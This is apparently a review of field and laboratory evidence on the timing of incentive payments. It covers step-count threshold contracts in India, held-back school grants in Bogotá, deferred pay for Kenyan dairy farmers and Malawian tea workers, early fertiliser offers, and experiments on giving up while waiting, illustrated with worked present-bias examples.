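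Few other exercise trials can show whether the timing of rewards matters, because they rarely change the timing alone. Of the six trials that Vitzthum and colleagues reviewed in 2024, only the gym trial spread one total over time in different ways. *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (2017) compared immediate with delayed rewards, each worth roughly $44 in total, but only the immediate rewards depended on meeting a daily step goal. The BE ACTIVE trial, published in 2024, did not compare ways of spreading the money, but it shows that an effect on walking can last. Leisure Opportunities, a trade publication, reported that people who got both money and a game still took 576 extra steps a day six months later.

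Rising payments have a better record in treatment for drug use. *Changing health behaviors using financial incentives*, a 2019 review, states that people respond more to rising rewards than to constant or falling ones, and describes schemes in which patients earn points for each drug-free urine sample. The points increase with every clean sample in a row, and a failed or missed test resets them to the starting value, so patients who have built up a high rate risk losing it. In the step trial, by contrast, someone on rising pay could skip the first twelve days and still earn the top rate on the last two.

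## Walking for pay in India: more frequent payment against weekly thresholds

A trial in Coimbatore, in southern India, varied how soon people were paid and whether one day's pay depended on walking on other days, whereas the gym and step trials varied how much people earned in different weeks. Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2024), in *Designing Incentives for Impatient People*, found that paying sooner made no detectable difference, while linking pay across days produced about as much walking for less money.

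### Six ways to pay for 10,000 steps

The 3,192 participants were aged 30 to 65 and had diabetes or high blood sugar. Before the trial, they averaged about 7,000 steps a day and reached 10,000 on a quarter of days. For twelve weeks, the standard contract paid them 20 rupees (about 30 US cents) in mobile phone credit for each day of at least 10,000 steps. Twenty rupees is about 4 per cent of an average participant's daily household income.

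| Group | People | Pay for a day that met the target | When the credit arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 902 | 20 rupees | Every week |
| Daily | 166 | 20 rupees | The same night |
| Monthly | 164 | 20 rupees | Every four weeks |
| Four-day threshold | 794 | 20 rupees, if at least four days that week met it | Every week |
| Five-day threshold | 312 | 20 rupees, if at least five days that week met it | Every week |
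| Small payment | 66 | 10 rupees | Every week |
| Pedometer only | 203 | Nothing | – |
| Control, no pedometer | 585 | Nothing | – |

Someone on the four-day threshold earned nothing for meeting the target on three days in a week, 80 rupees for four days, and 100 rupees for five.

The daily, weekly and monthly groups earned the same amount for the same walking and differed only in when they were paid, which is a total-preserving shift. The threshold contracts paid either the same as the weekly contract or less for any given week of walking, so they worked like weekly pay with a penalty for falling short. A commitment device also relies on a penalty, but here the researchers assigned the contract, so participants did not have to foresee a need for it.

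Everyone on a paid contract got a text message confirming each day's earnings, and surveyors encouraged all of them to walk at least four or five days a week. Faster feedback or a weekly goal therefore can't explain differences between the contracts.

### Why linking the days can help

Most of the models so far applied the same β to later effort and later rewards. The argument for thresholds requires a separate number for each, because a person may care little about tomorrow's effort and still value tomorrow's money almost in full.

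Aggarwal and colleagues give the example of a worker who must work for two days and needs at least $10 to make up for each day's effort. She discounts tomorrow's effort by half but doesn't discount tomorrow's money. If the employer pays her separately for each day, each payment must cover that day's effort, for a total of $20. If the employer instead pays a single sum on day two, only if she has worked both days, $15 is enough, because on day one she values the effort ahead at $10 + 0.5 × $10 = $15. On day two, stopping would spare her $10 of effort but lose her the $15, so she finishes.

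Her first day's work earns nothing by itself, but it gives her the chance to earn $15 tomorrow for work that, seen from today, feels like a burden of only $5. That chance is worth $10 to her, just enough to make up for today's effort.

The next table extends the example to people who also discount money. It shows the smallest total payment, in dollars, that gets them to do both days' work.

| What the person counts at half if it comes tomorrow | One payment on day two for both days | Separate payments, both on day two | Separate payments, each on the day of the work |
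|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Effort | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Money | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Paying sooner saves money only if people discount future money, while a threshold that links pay across days saves money only if they discount future effort and are patient about money. Otherwise, the delay in payment cancels the saving. For two equally hard days, Aggarwal and colleagues prove that a threshold does better than separate payments at the same rate if the weight on tomorrow's effort is below 2d − 1, where d is the weight on tomorrow's money. If d is 0.9, for example, the weight on tomorrow's effort must be below 0.8.

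Suppose a walk takes effort worth 24 rupees, so nobody would do one for the trial's rate of 20. Under the five-day threshold, five walks earn 100 rupees. A woman who counts later effort at half puts the effort of all five at 24 + 0.5 × 96 = 72 rupees, so she starts. After each walk, less effort remains and she can still earn the full 100 rupees, so she has more reason to go on. A man who counts later effort in full puts it at 120 rupees and doesn't start.

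This works on both naive and sophisticated people because it depends on how they feel today about later effort, not on what they predict about themselves. As with the student's essay, it can fail when the last step of a plan is much harder than the others, because a naive person may start the plan and then quit without pay. This should be uncommon in the trial, since walks on different days should take roughly equal effort, although illness or a family emergency could have the same effect.

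A threshold can also be too low. *Designing Incentives for Impatient People* (Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, contrasts the Indian thresholds with a gym contract that required attendance on only 12 days out of 28 and paid nothing for additional days. With so many spare days, a naive person can keep putting off the first visit. The Indian contracts left two or three spare days a week and paid for every day above the threshold.

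### Walking, cost and health

People with a pedometer but no payment met the target on 29 per cent of days. The table shows how much each contract added, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Contract | Extra days meeting the target | Extra steps a day | Rupees paid per day that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 21 points (17 to 25) | 1,388 | 20 |
| Daily | 20 points (14 to 26) | 1,123 | 20 |
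| Monthly | 18 points (12 to 23) | 1,274 | 20 |
| Both thresholds together | 20 points (16 to 24) | 1,216 | 18 |
| Small payment | 14 points (6 to 21) | 732 | 10 |

These effects are large compared with the 307 extra steps a day in the American step trial. People walked about as much under the thresholds as under the weekly contract, and the thresholds cost less because they paid nothing for successful days in weeks that fell short. These unpaid days made up 10 per cent of all successful days under the four-day threshold and 15 per cent under the five-day one.

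All the contracts paid for some days on which people would have walked 10,000 steps anyway. Allowing for those, each extra successful day cost about 48 rupees under weekly pay, 44 under the thresholds and 31 under the small payment. Halving the rate saved far more per extra day than adding a threshold did, but it lost about a third of the extra walking, and only 66 people received the small payment. Aggarwal and colleagues reason that a threshold contract with a higher daily rate would produce more walking than weekly pay for the same total cost. The trial did not include this fixed-budget test.

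Paying more often had no visible effect. The reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about 5 points when comparing daily or monthly pay with weekly pay, so there could still be a modest benefit that this comparison missed. A closer test looked at how walking changed before each payment. If people were impatient for the money, they should have walked more as payday approached, and those with a strong present bias should have walked sharply more on payday itself. Walking stayed flat through both the weekly and monthly pay cycles. If the effect of delay grows steadily with each day of waiting, these data rule out a gain of even 0.3 points from switching from weekly to daily pay.

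The form of payment, phone credit, may explain some of this. The average participant had 29 rupees of credit and used less than 7 a day, so another 20 rupees would not have let them do anything that night that they couldn't already do. Aggarwal and colleagues note, however, that an earlier study of data-entry workers in Mysore, also in southern India, found that people worked harder as payday came closer.

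The health results are encouraging but modest. At the end, people on any of the paid contracts had random blood sugar (a reading taken without fasting) about 6 mg/dL lower than the control group's, with an interval from 13 lower to 1 higher. Among those who began with above-median blood sugar, it was about 13 mg/dL lower, with an interval from 1 to 24 lower. The measure the researchers had registered in advance was HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over about three months. It did not improve significantly, though their portable device measured it poorly. Mental health improved slightly and physical fitness did not. The trial was too small to compare the contracts' effects on health.

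Some of the extra walking lasted. In the twelve weeks after payments ended, people who had been on a paid contract walked 537 more steps a day than those who had not (confidence interval about 100 to 970). The whole programme cost 1,700 rupees, or $26, per person.

### Who does worse under a threshold

If thresholds work by making later effort look small, they should work best for people who discount future effort heavily. Aggarwal and colleagues split participants at the median score on an impatience questionnaire. Compared with weekly pay, thresholds led to about 2 more successful days per hundred in the more impatient half and about 4 fewer in the less impatient half. The difference between the halves is 6.5 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 12.6.

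The evidence for that gap is borderline. In the 2023 version, Aggarwal and colleagues estimated it at 6.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 12.8. Other results strengthen the case. A similar gap appears with a second index that covers almost twice as many people, and two further measures of impatience give results in the same direction. Adjusting for how much people walked beforehand, their income and their tolerance for risk barely changes the result. A model fitted to the trial's data also predicts the gap. In the model, each 0.1 fall in the weight on later effort improves the best linked contract by 3 points relative to a contract that pays for each day separately.

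Suppose walking takes a man effort worth 10 rupees on each of three days of the week and 40 rupees on each of the others. Under weekly pay, he walks on the three easy days and comes out 30 rupees ahead. Meeting the five-day threshold would take effort worth 110 rupees and earn him 100. If he is patient, he refuses, so the sponsor gets three fewer days of exercise than under weekly pay and he misses out on the 30-rupee gain.

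An impatient man facing the same week starts walking, because on the first morning the effort seems to be only 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. He completes all five walks, and the sponsor counts him as a success. But he has put in 110 worth of effort to earn 100, so by his own patient judgment he would have done better on weekly pay, unless two more walks improve his health enough to make up the difference.

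People who just miss the threshold lose more obviously, because their successful days go unpaid. Over twelve weeks, these days came to about four per person under the four-day threshold and six under the five-day one, worth roughly 80 and 130 rupees. Some of these people would have walked anyway, so not all of that effort was wasted. Weeks just below the threshold were also rarer than under weekly pay or with a pedometer alone. Some people probably walked an extra day to qualify, while others gave up on the week. Because the average did not change, these two effects must have roughly cancelled out.

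Aggarwal and colleagues found little sign that the thresholds left people feeling cheated. At the end, most participants said they would like to continue, and those on thresholds were as keen as the rest. Impatient people were no more likely than patient ones to walk without being paid. This is some reassurance that thresholds were better than no payment, but the people who answered had never tried weekly pay, so their answers are weak evidence of which contract they would have preferred.

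### Measuring impatience over effort and over money

The questionnaire asked how much people agreed with five statements, including "I'm always saying: I'll do it tomorrow" and one about being on time for appointments. The researchers had first tried a more exact method, in which participants divided a fixed amount of walking between dates on a screen. Many did not understand it, and the answers of 44 per cent of participants gave no usable estimate.

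To check the questionnaire, Aggarwal and colleagues later gave it to 71 similar people and offered to pay them for a deliberately tedious task, phoning an automated line and listening to a useless 30-second recording. People chose how many calls to make today, tomorrow, or about a week later, at several rates of pay. On average they chose 6.4 calls for today and between 7.0 and 7.5 for each later date. Since the pay was the same, the difference suggests that calls felt more burdensome when they had to be made today. The choices imply a β for effort of 0.57, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. The estimate was close to 1 for people below the median on the questionnaire and 0.18 for those above it.

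In the main trial, a simpler set of choices gave 0.85 for effort and 0.96 for phone credit. People who were impatient about effort were no more likely than others to be impatient about phone credit.

Present bias shows less clearly in choices about money than in choices about effort, because people with savings can spend before a payment arrives, but nobody can store or borrow effort. Earlier experiments had found the same contrast, but in those where people also predicted their own choices, payment for all the work usually came at a later date. Estimating β from those experiments required assuming that it was the same for effort and money.

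An online experiment run in 2021 and 2022 removed that assumption. Over three consecutive days, 115 people decided how many typing jobs to do that day or on a later one, at rates from 1p to 9p a job. Everyone was paid on the evening of the third day, so people deciding on the first two days had to wait for the money, while those deciding on the third got it the same day. People took on about 14 per cent more tasks for a later day than for the same day, but having to wait for the money made no significant difference. The estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and 0.95 to 1.09 for money, and people foresaw about three-quarters of their own shift away from immediate work.

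Some people can be impatient for money even when the average is near 1. About as many participants leaned towards earlier money as towards later money, so faster pay might help some of them even if it doesn't change the group's average. The sums were also tiny, at most £1.17 a day for the typing.

Measured present bias also depends on whether people know their choice will be carried out. In experiments like these, people make many choices and the researchers carry out one at random, so any given choice probably won't count. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, either two days ahead or just before the work began, and found far more present bias when the consequence was certain. If that holds generally, the figures of 0.57 and 0.70 to 0.79 understate how strongly people resist work they know they must do now.

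### Choosing a scheme for each person

A sponsor could give thresholds to impatient people and weekly pay to everyone else. Andreoni, Callen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Preference Estimates to Customize Incentives*, tested a similar kind of tailoring with workers on two-day polio vaccination drives in Pakistan. They measured each worker's discounting with a short exercise in dividing up work, then used the result to set a contract meant to produce equal effort on both days. The tailored contracts produced a more even split than contracts set at random. This shows that a brief measurement can predict how people will spread their work. Because the contracts were designed to even out effort, the study doesn't show that tailoring gets more work done or stops people quitting.

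Aggarwal and colleagues estimated that, in the Indian trial, giving a threshold only to people who scored as impatient would increase walking compared with giving everyone a threshold, but would also cost more per successful day. By the estimates above, moving the less impatient half to weekly pay would recover about 4 points for them, or 2 points across the whole group, but the sponsor would have to pay for every successful day in that half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the sponsor values a day's walk. Giving thresholds to anyone who scored as impatient on either of two measures did better than relying on one.

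We can't infer much about a single person from measures this weak. Among the 71 people who made the phone calls, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was about 0.13 to 0.15. If both follow a bell curve, about 55 per cent of people would fall on the same side of the median on both measures, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both measures contain a lot of error, so the questionnaire may track real impatience better than this correlation suggests, but nobody has a precise enough measure to check it against.

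People might also give false answers to get the contract they want, since a weekly contract without a threshold always pays at least as much for the same walking. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore predicted impatience from facts that are harder to fake, such as age, sex and medical readings. This prediction separated people about as well as the questionnaire did: the effect of the thresholds differed by 6 points between those predicted to be more and less impatient. False answers may not be a serious problem, though. In a similar walking programme in Coimbatore, Dizon-Ross and Zucker found that people did not misreport their characteristics to avoid a harder step target, apparently because they saw that an easier one might not help their health.

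Letting people choose would make measurement unnecessary. Before the trial, participants said whether they preferred each threshold to weekly pay, knowing that the researchers would honour a few of the choices. About half preferred the threshold. The thresholds raised walking by about 6 points more among people who chose both thresholds than among people who chose neither, about the same gap as with the questionnaire. But people may choose a threshold because they already expect to reach it, in which case the sponsor saves less. Those who chose thresholds were indeed paid for a slightly larger share of their successful days. The thresholds also seemed to help impatient people who had not asked for them, and a scheme that relied on volunteers would miss them.

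When most people are impatient over effort, as the Indian participants seem to have been, a sponsor may therefore do nearly as well by giving everyone the same threshold. A uniform threshold would be more harmful for people who are mostly patient or whose free days vary a lot from week to week.

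## School grants in Colombia and farm income in Kenya: when paying later works better

Walking in Coimbatore took effort but no money, which may be one reason it mattered so little whether people's phone credit arrived every night or every four weeks. In Bogotá, families pay for enrolment, uniforms and books at the start of each school year, and 64 per cent of dropouts give the high cost as their main reason for leaving. If a school grant arrives in small amounts through the year, a family may have spent it by the time the bill comes.

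In 2005, the city tested a grant that held some of the money back until then. Barrera-Osorio, Bertrand and colleagues (2011) helped design the trial and reported its first-year results.

### A third of the grant in December

The city invited poor families in two districts to register their children, and 13,433 eligible students signed up. Lotteries decided who got a grant. In San Cristóbal, 3,427 students got a regular grant, 3,424 got one with part of the money held back, and 4,056 got nothing. In Suba, 1,133 older students got a grant with a graduation bonus, and 1,393 got nothing. Students earned the monthly amounts by attending at least 80 per cent of school days.

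| Grant | Earned each month, paid every two months | Paid later |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 30,000 pesos (about $15) | Nothing |
| Held-back | 20,000 pesos | Another 10,000 pesos for each month earned, all in December |
| Graduation bonus | 20,000 pesos | 600,000 pesos after finishing school, either on starting further study or a year later |

A student who always met the target would earn 300,000 pesos a year under either of the first two grants, so holding part of it back is a total-preserving shift, apart from a small loss to inflation. The December payment could reach 100,000 pesos, while families were spending about 250,000 a year on schooling. Students had already earned this money by attending, so they received it whether or not they re-enrolled. It gave families cash when they had to pay for the new school year.

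The graduation bonus changed the total paid as well as the timing. The bonus of 600,000 pesos equals what a student would give up in monthly payments over six years of secondary school. But the students in Suba had at most three years left, so they gave up no more than 300,000 pesos.

### Attendance, re-enrolment and further study

Without a grant, students attended on 78 to 79 per cent of days, 70 to 74 per cent re-enrolled the next year, and about a fifth of those in their final year went on to further study. The table shows how many percentage points each grant added, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the standard errors.

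| Grant | Attendance | Re-enrolment | Further study, final-year students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3.2 (1.8 to 4.6) | 1.1 (−0.9 to 3.1) | 4.3 (−2.6 to 11.2) |
| Held-back | 2.7 (1.3 to 4.1) | 4.0 (1.8 to 6.2) | 9.4 (2.7 to 16.1) |
| Graduation bonus | 5.6 (1.7 to 9.5) | 3.7 (0.0 to 7.4) | 48.9 (41.3 to 56.5) |

The held-back grant got students to class about as well as the regular one, although it paid a third less at the time. It also brought more of them back the following year, a statistically significant difference. The records behind both results are good, because assistants called the roll on surprise visits to classrooms and the city supplied the enrolment data.

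The figures for further study are less reliable because they come from about 800 students across the two districts and rely on what families told surveyors. In the same survey, families in San Cristóbal reported that 98 per cent of younger students had re-enrolled, when official records suggested 74 per cent. The difference between the regular and held-back grants is not statistically significant for further study. The very large effect of the graduation bonus also needs checking against records, since families knew that the programme was meant to get students into further study and may have over-reported it.

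### The poorest students and those most likely to leave

The held-back grant's advantage in re-enrolment came from poorer families. In the bottom two-thirds by income, who earned less than about $190 a month, the regular grant raised re-enrolment by 0.2 points, and the held-back grant raised it by 3.4 points more. In the top third, the two grants raised it by 3.1 and 4.3 points, which are too close to tell apart.

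Barrera-Osorio and colleagues also used each student's background to predict their chance of re-enrolling without a grant. For about 13 per cent of students, that chance was below 40 per cent. The held-back grant raised re-enrolment among these students by 12.6 percentage points on average. The regular grant had no clear effect at any level of risk.

The attendance figures show no sign that holding money back hurt the poorest families, who might have needed every peso straight away, for instance to replace what a child could earn by working. In the poorer two-thirds, attendance rose by 1.7 points under the regular grant and 1.8 under the held-back one. The regular grant did better only in the richest third, where attendance rose by 6.7 points, compared with 4.7 under the held-back grant.

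Lower re-enrolment among siblings may have offset some of the gain. In families that registered two children, a child who lost the lottery was 7.3 percentage points less likely to re-enrol if their sibling had won. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues had to combine all the grants for this comparison, so it can't show whether the timing of the money mattered.

### Eleven years later

Barrera-Osorio, Linden and Saavedra (2017), in *Medium- and Long-Term Educational Consequences of Alternative Conditional Cash Transfer Designs*, followed the same students through official records up to 2016. The held-back grant reduced the secondary school dropout rate by 3.2 percentage points, from 38 per cent. It had no clear effect on how many students overall took the school-leaving examination, which nearly everyone who finishes school takes.

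The grant made more difference to students who were already in the last three grades in 2005. By 2012, the held-back grant had raised the share entering higher education by 3.6 percentage points, from 31 per cent, while the regular grant had not raised it. By 2016, the gain had fallen to 2.8 points and was only marginally significant, because students without grants had begun to catch up. The held-back grant therefore seems to have led many students to enter higher education sooner, and perhaps a few to enter who otherwise never would have.

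The delay's effect on graduation is less clear. By 2016, the regular grant had raised the share of these older students with a degree by 1.6 percentage points and the held-back grant by 1.9, from a base of 10 per cent. The two estimates are close, and both are only marginally significant. When the long-term results are tested on their own, they are not jointly significant for any of the grants. The case for holding money back is strongest for secondary school and for entering higher education on time.

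In the records, the graduation bonus raised entry to higher education by 5.7 points by 2012, far less than the 48.9 points in the survey. The two figures cover different grades, and the records leave out courses at the national job-training agency, so misreporting may not explain the whole gap. All of the increase was at low-quality colleges, whereas the held-back grant mainly sent students to universities. Students got the bonus a year sooner if they enrolled somewhere, which gave them a reason to take whatever place they could get quickly. The bonus did not increase the number who completed a degree.

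The follow-up also found no difference in effects between poorer and less poor students, which Barrera-Osorio and colleagues take as evidence that the grant didn't work by relieving a shortage of cash. However, they measured poverty by a government score and looked at different outcomes, so the new result doesn't contradict the first-year finding on re-enrolment. They suggest that the delay may instead have helped families save, or that the grant may have acted like a scholarship for older students already inclined to continue.

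### Farmers who pay to be paid later

The families in Bogotá could not choose when they were paid, but dairy farmers in Kiambu County, in central Kenya, can. They can sell milk to small traders, who mostly pay cash each day, or to a large cooperative that pays once a month. In October 2014 the traders paid about 38 shillings a litre and the cooperative 31, yet about half of the farmers in the area regularly sold to the cooperative.

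Other differences between the buyers could explain this, so Casaburi and Macchiavello (2018), in *Firm and Market Response to Saving Constraints*, had the cooperative itself offer both kinds of payment. For the next month, 96 farmers could choose between the usual monthly pay and daily pay that was 5 shillings a litre higher, or about 15 per cent. Eighty-six per cent chose monthly pay. A farmer delivering 10 litres a day, roughly the output of one cow, would give up 1,500 shillings over the month by choosing monthly pay.

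To see how late pay can be worth that much, suppose a woman with β = 0.5 sells milk for 100 on Monday and 100 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she could buy a water tank that costs 200 and is worth 290 to her. If she is paid in cash each day and saves Monday's pay, she has 200 on Tuesday. Spending it that day is worth 200 to her, while the tank is worth only 0.5 × 290 = 145, so she spends the money. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this on Monday and doesn't save at all.

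If the buyer instead pays her 200 on Wednesday, she buys the tank. On the Sunday before, that is worth 145 to her, while daily pay is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. She would still choose to wait if daily pay rose to 115 a day, because it would be worth only 0.5 × 230 = 115. Late pay is a commitment device, and she pays for it by accepting the lower price. A naive woman would take the 115 a day, expecting to buy the tank and have 30 left over, but would then spend it all.

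A second experiment tested for this kind of foresight. The cooperative offered 95 other farmers the extra 5 shillings whichever of two options they chose. They could have ordinary monthly pay, or decide each day whether to take that day's money at once or leave it until the end of the month. More than nine in ten refused the flexible option, even though it would have let them leave all their money until the end of the month. The woman in the example would refuse it too, because on Tuesday she would prefer to take that day's 100 at once. Taking it and leaving Monday's 100 until Wednesday would be worth 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, slightly more than the tank.

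Fear of theft or pressure from relatives does not easily explain the refusals, since a farmer with those worries could have left the money with the cooperative every day and kept the option of taking it in an emergency. Habit is a stronger rival explanation, because these farmers were used to monthly pay, but in a further experiment with three litres of milk, about 80 per cent of farmers switched to daily pay when it was 10 shillings higher. When asked for their reasons in the two main experiments, 42 to 47 per cent mentioned savings targets, and 26 to 36 per cent said they did not trust themselves with the cash.

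Most of these farmers had bank accounts, and many belonged to savings groups. Late pay has advantages over both because farmers don't get the money until the payout, and the cooperative can stop buying from those who sell their milk elsewhere for quick cash. Farmers still sold some milk to traders, which gave them money for daily expenses.

Farmers also have to trust a buyer who pays late. In games with 55 farmers and traders they knew, only 14 per cent of farmers sold any milk for monthly pay when the trader was free to default, compared with 90 per cent when the experimenters guaranteed the payment. Without a guarantee, ensuring that the trader would have the money at the end of the month made no difference, so farmers seem to have feared that traders would keep the money rather than that they would spend it too soon. Traders therefore offer the cooperative little competition for monthly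 sales, which lets it pay a low price for milk.

Nearly all the farmers in these experiments chose late pay, which shows strong demand among people who already sold to the cooperative. But the experiments don't show how late pay affected farmers, because too few stayed on daily pay to compare the two groups' savings or purchases.

### Deferred wages on a tea estate

Some of that evidence comes from a trial in Malawi. *Pay Me Later* (Brune, Chyn and Kerwin, 2021) studied a scheme that let workers on a large tea estate put part of each pay packet aside for three months, until the end of the main season. Workers set a minimum to take home and a maximum to put aside, and could get the money early only by leaving the scheme for good. The scheme paid no interest, and with inflation of about 15 per cent a year, the savings lost some of their value.

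Of 1,897 workers who heard about the scheme, 870, or 46 per cent, still wanted to join when enrolment began. Brune and colleagues enrolled half of them at random. Those workers put aside 14 per cent of their wages on average, and their total savings rose. In the two weeks after the payout, two-thirds of their additional spending went on large purchases. Four months later, they owned 10 per cent more in durable goods by value, much of it materials for improving their houses. However, the scheme had no detectable effect on purchases of assets, one of the outcomes the researchers had named in advance.

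The estate then offered the scheme to the same workers twice more. Two years after the first round began, they were 7.7 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a metal roof. A roof is a good test of a long plan because a worker who spends the money early ends up without one. But the comparison covers only workers who wanted to join, so it doesn't show what late pay would do for the 54 per cent who did not.

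Help with self-control was only part of the scheme's appeal. In a follow-up experiment, some workers had to bring their deposits to a convenient place at work, while for others the estate deducted the money from their pay. Similar numbers signed up, but those who had to make deposits themselves saved half as much. Many people who reported no trouble with self-control also joined the automatic scheme. Brune and colleagues think that workers lacked a safe and easy place to keep money, which even a perfectly patient person would need.

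### Fertiliser just after the harvest

People whose money won't last until they need it can also buy early. Many maize farmers in western Kenya do not use fertiliser that appears profitable. They have money after one harvest but don't need the fertiliser until the next crop is growing. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2009) tested whether a small benefit at harvest time would get them to buy it early.

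Their model assumes that present bias comes and goes, that farmers underestimate how often it will return, and that buying fertiliser involves a small fixed cost, such as a trip to town. Suppose fertiliser costs 20, the trip takes effort worth 4, and the extra crop is worth 35. A farmer's β is 0.8 in a patient spell and 0.4 in an impatient one. Just after the harvest he is patient, so buying now is worth −24 + 0.8 × 35 = 4. Setting the 20 aside and making the trip later seems better, at −20 + 0.8 × (−4 + 35) = 4.8, so he waits.

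If he is still patient when the crop needs fertiliser, he buys it. If he is impatient, buying is worth −24 + 0.4 × 35 = −10, so he spends the money on something else. If he had known that he had a one in two chance of becoming impatient, waiting would have been worth only 0.4, and he would have bought at once. In this example, he waits only if he thinks the chance is below one in eleven.

Free delivery just after the harvest saves him the trip and raises the value of buying now to 8, so he buys. Even a benefit worth 1 would be enough, since he was gaining only 0.8 by waiting. Once he is impatient, the sponsor has to offer benefits worth at least 10, and he can buy only if he still has enough money. The early offer also needs a deadline, because if delivery were free later as well, buying now and buying later would both seem worth 8, and he would have no reason to act today.

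J-PAL (2011), a research network that promotes randomised trials, lists the four offers in the experiment.

| Offer | Benefit | When the farmer could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Free delivery | Immediately after the previous harvest |
| Farmer's choice | Free delivery | At a time the farmer chose |
| Late | Free delivery | During the growing season, when farmers apply fertiliser |
| Late with subsidy | Free delivery and half price | During the growing season, when farmers apply fertiliser |

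Farmers responded more to free delivery just after the harvest than to later discounts. When they could choose between schedules, many chose one that led them to buy in advance. That suggests some awareness that they might not have the money later, because a farmer who was sure of still having it would not need to tie it up months early.

J-PAL's *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary of the trial, also reports that the offer did not lead farmers to use more fertiliser in later seasons. If the offer had worked by teaching farmers that fertiliser is profitable, at least some should have kept buying it.

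The early offer changed the total benefit as well as its timing, since it gave farmers free delivery they would otherwise have had to pay for. Comparing early with late free delivery comes closer to changing only the timing of the benefit, because the benefit was the same at both dates. But the early offer also moved the farmer's own payment forward, so the two offers differ in the timing of both the benefit and the payment.

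A heavy subsidy can also lead farmers with no present bias to use too much fertiliser, while early free delivery hardly changes what they do. Duflo and colleagues calculate that small early discounts would therefore leave farmers better off than either heavy subsidies or no help at all.

### When the bill comes and how long cash lasts

The Bogotá grant paid out money when the school bill was due, while the fertiliser offer let farmers buy when they had money. Either approach can help when a plan includes a large expense some months away and cash would not last until then.

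Spending even a small share of its savings each month can leave a family unable to pay a school bill. Suppose a family saves the 10,000 pesos a month by which the regular grant exceeded the held-back one, and after ten months faces a bill of 60,000. If it keeps 90 per cent of its savings from each month to the next, it has about 65,000 and can pay, but if it keeps 80 per cent, it has only about 45,000. The held-back grant would give the family 100,000 in either case. A family that kept all of its savings would have the same 100,000 on either schedule, so the timing would matter only to families that spend some along the way.

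If the bill comes in the first month, the sponsor would instead have to pay more of the total at the start, because the held-back money arrives long after the family needed it and even the regular grant supplies only 10,000 extra. A payment that comes after the work that earned it can still arrive in time for the next step. The best schedules in the three-step project also paid at the hard step, but there the reward made up for effort, and nobody had to save it to pay for anything.

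Whether holding money back helps also depends on what people would otherwise spend it on. It helps them keep to their plan if they would spend the money on temptations they later regret, but it could harm them if they need it for medicine or food. In that case, emergency withdrawals are worth allowing even if some people misuse them. The Malawian scheme allowed these, while families in Bogotá had to wait until December. Where people mainly lack a safe place to keep money, a secure account they can use freely might work as well as paying them later.

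Asking people how patient they are may not reveal which payment schedule suits them. Kramer and Kunst (2020), in *Intertemporal choice and income regularity*, point out that experiments on time preference suggest people want to be paid early, while field studies often find farmers deferring their regular payments. One possible reason is that the experiments usually ask about a single sum, which is as useful today as next month, whereas a farmer who defers daily milk payments for a month may receive enough at once to buy a water tank.

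## Laboratory tests of rewards given during the wait or the work

The families in Bogotá and the dairy farmers in Kenya had bills to pay and money to protect, so a later payment could help them for several reasons. Laboratory experiments remove most of those reasons and can record the exact second someone gives up. Most provide little evidence about re-timing, though, because they add a reward or change the length of the wait. The main exception is *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which compares a bonus paid immediately with the same bonus paid three days later.

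### When giving up on a wait is sensible

In the simplest experiments, people only have to wait, and they can stop whenever they like. *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (McGuire and Kable, 2011) describes one with 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. A light stayed on for an unpredictable time, and the person got 15 cents when it went out. At any moment before then, they could take 1 cent instead and move on to the next light after a two-second pause. They had ten minutes to earn as much as they could.

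For half of the people, the waits were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. After some practice, someone who had already waited 6 seconds knew that the reward would come within 6 more. For the other people, half of the waits ended within 3.6 seconds, but a quarter lasted between 15.9 and 90 seconds. In this group, the longer a person had waited, the longer they could expect to go on waiting. If the reward had not come after 3.6 seconds, the median further wait was 12.3 seconds.

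To see how this affects the best strategy, suppose someone always gives up after t seconds. Let p be the share of rewards that arrive by then, and m the average wait for those rewards. On average, each light then pays 15p + (1 − p) cents and takes mp + t(1 − p) + 2 seconds, including the pause. Dividing the cents by the seconds and multiplying by 600 gives the earnings for the session.

| Strategy | Earnings with even waits | Earnings with a few very long waits |
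|---|---|---|
| Take 1 cent at once | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Give up after 2 seconds | $5.22 | about $11.40 |
| Always wait | $11.25 | about $6.00 |

The best possible earnings were about the same in both groups, but to get them, people had to be patient when the waits were even and give up quickly when a few waits were very long. People learned to do this, and a gap between the groups began to appear within about the first minute. On a measure of willingness to wait that ran up to 11 seconds, the median was 9.73 seconds with even waits and 3.34 seconds with a few very long ones.

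Some of the people who gave up had first decided to wait. Among the lights that people waited for at least a second, the medians were 10.74 and 7.38. From each second without a reward, the people in the mall could infer that they had probably met one of the long waits. The student who takes her notes on Monday and drops the essay on Tuesday also gives up after starting, but she has learned nothing new by Tuesday.

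With even waits, 12 of the 20 people came within a dollar of the best possible earnings, and the median was $10.69. With a few very long waits, the median was $7.29, and several people stayed very patient even though it cost them money.

In *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012), McGuire and Kable argue that a person who doesn't know how long a reward will take may be right to give up waiting for it. They point out that several of the best-known experiments on delayed gratification left the length of the wait open, so giving up in those experiments isn't clear evidence of weak self-control. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* repeated the waiting task with about 120 people, some of them under stress. Among the stressed people, those for whom waiting was worthwhile waited about 6.5 seconds longer than those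 for whom it wasn't, so people under stress also learned when to give up.

Neither version of the task gave people anything during a wait, so neither tests an interim reward. The results do suggest that if people abandon a plan because they can't tell how much of it is left, a sponsor could first try telling them, which may keep them on the plan without changing any payments.

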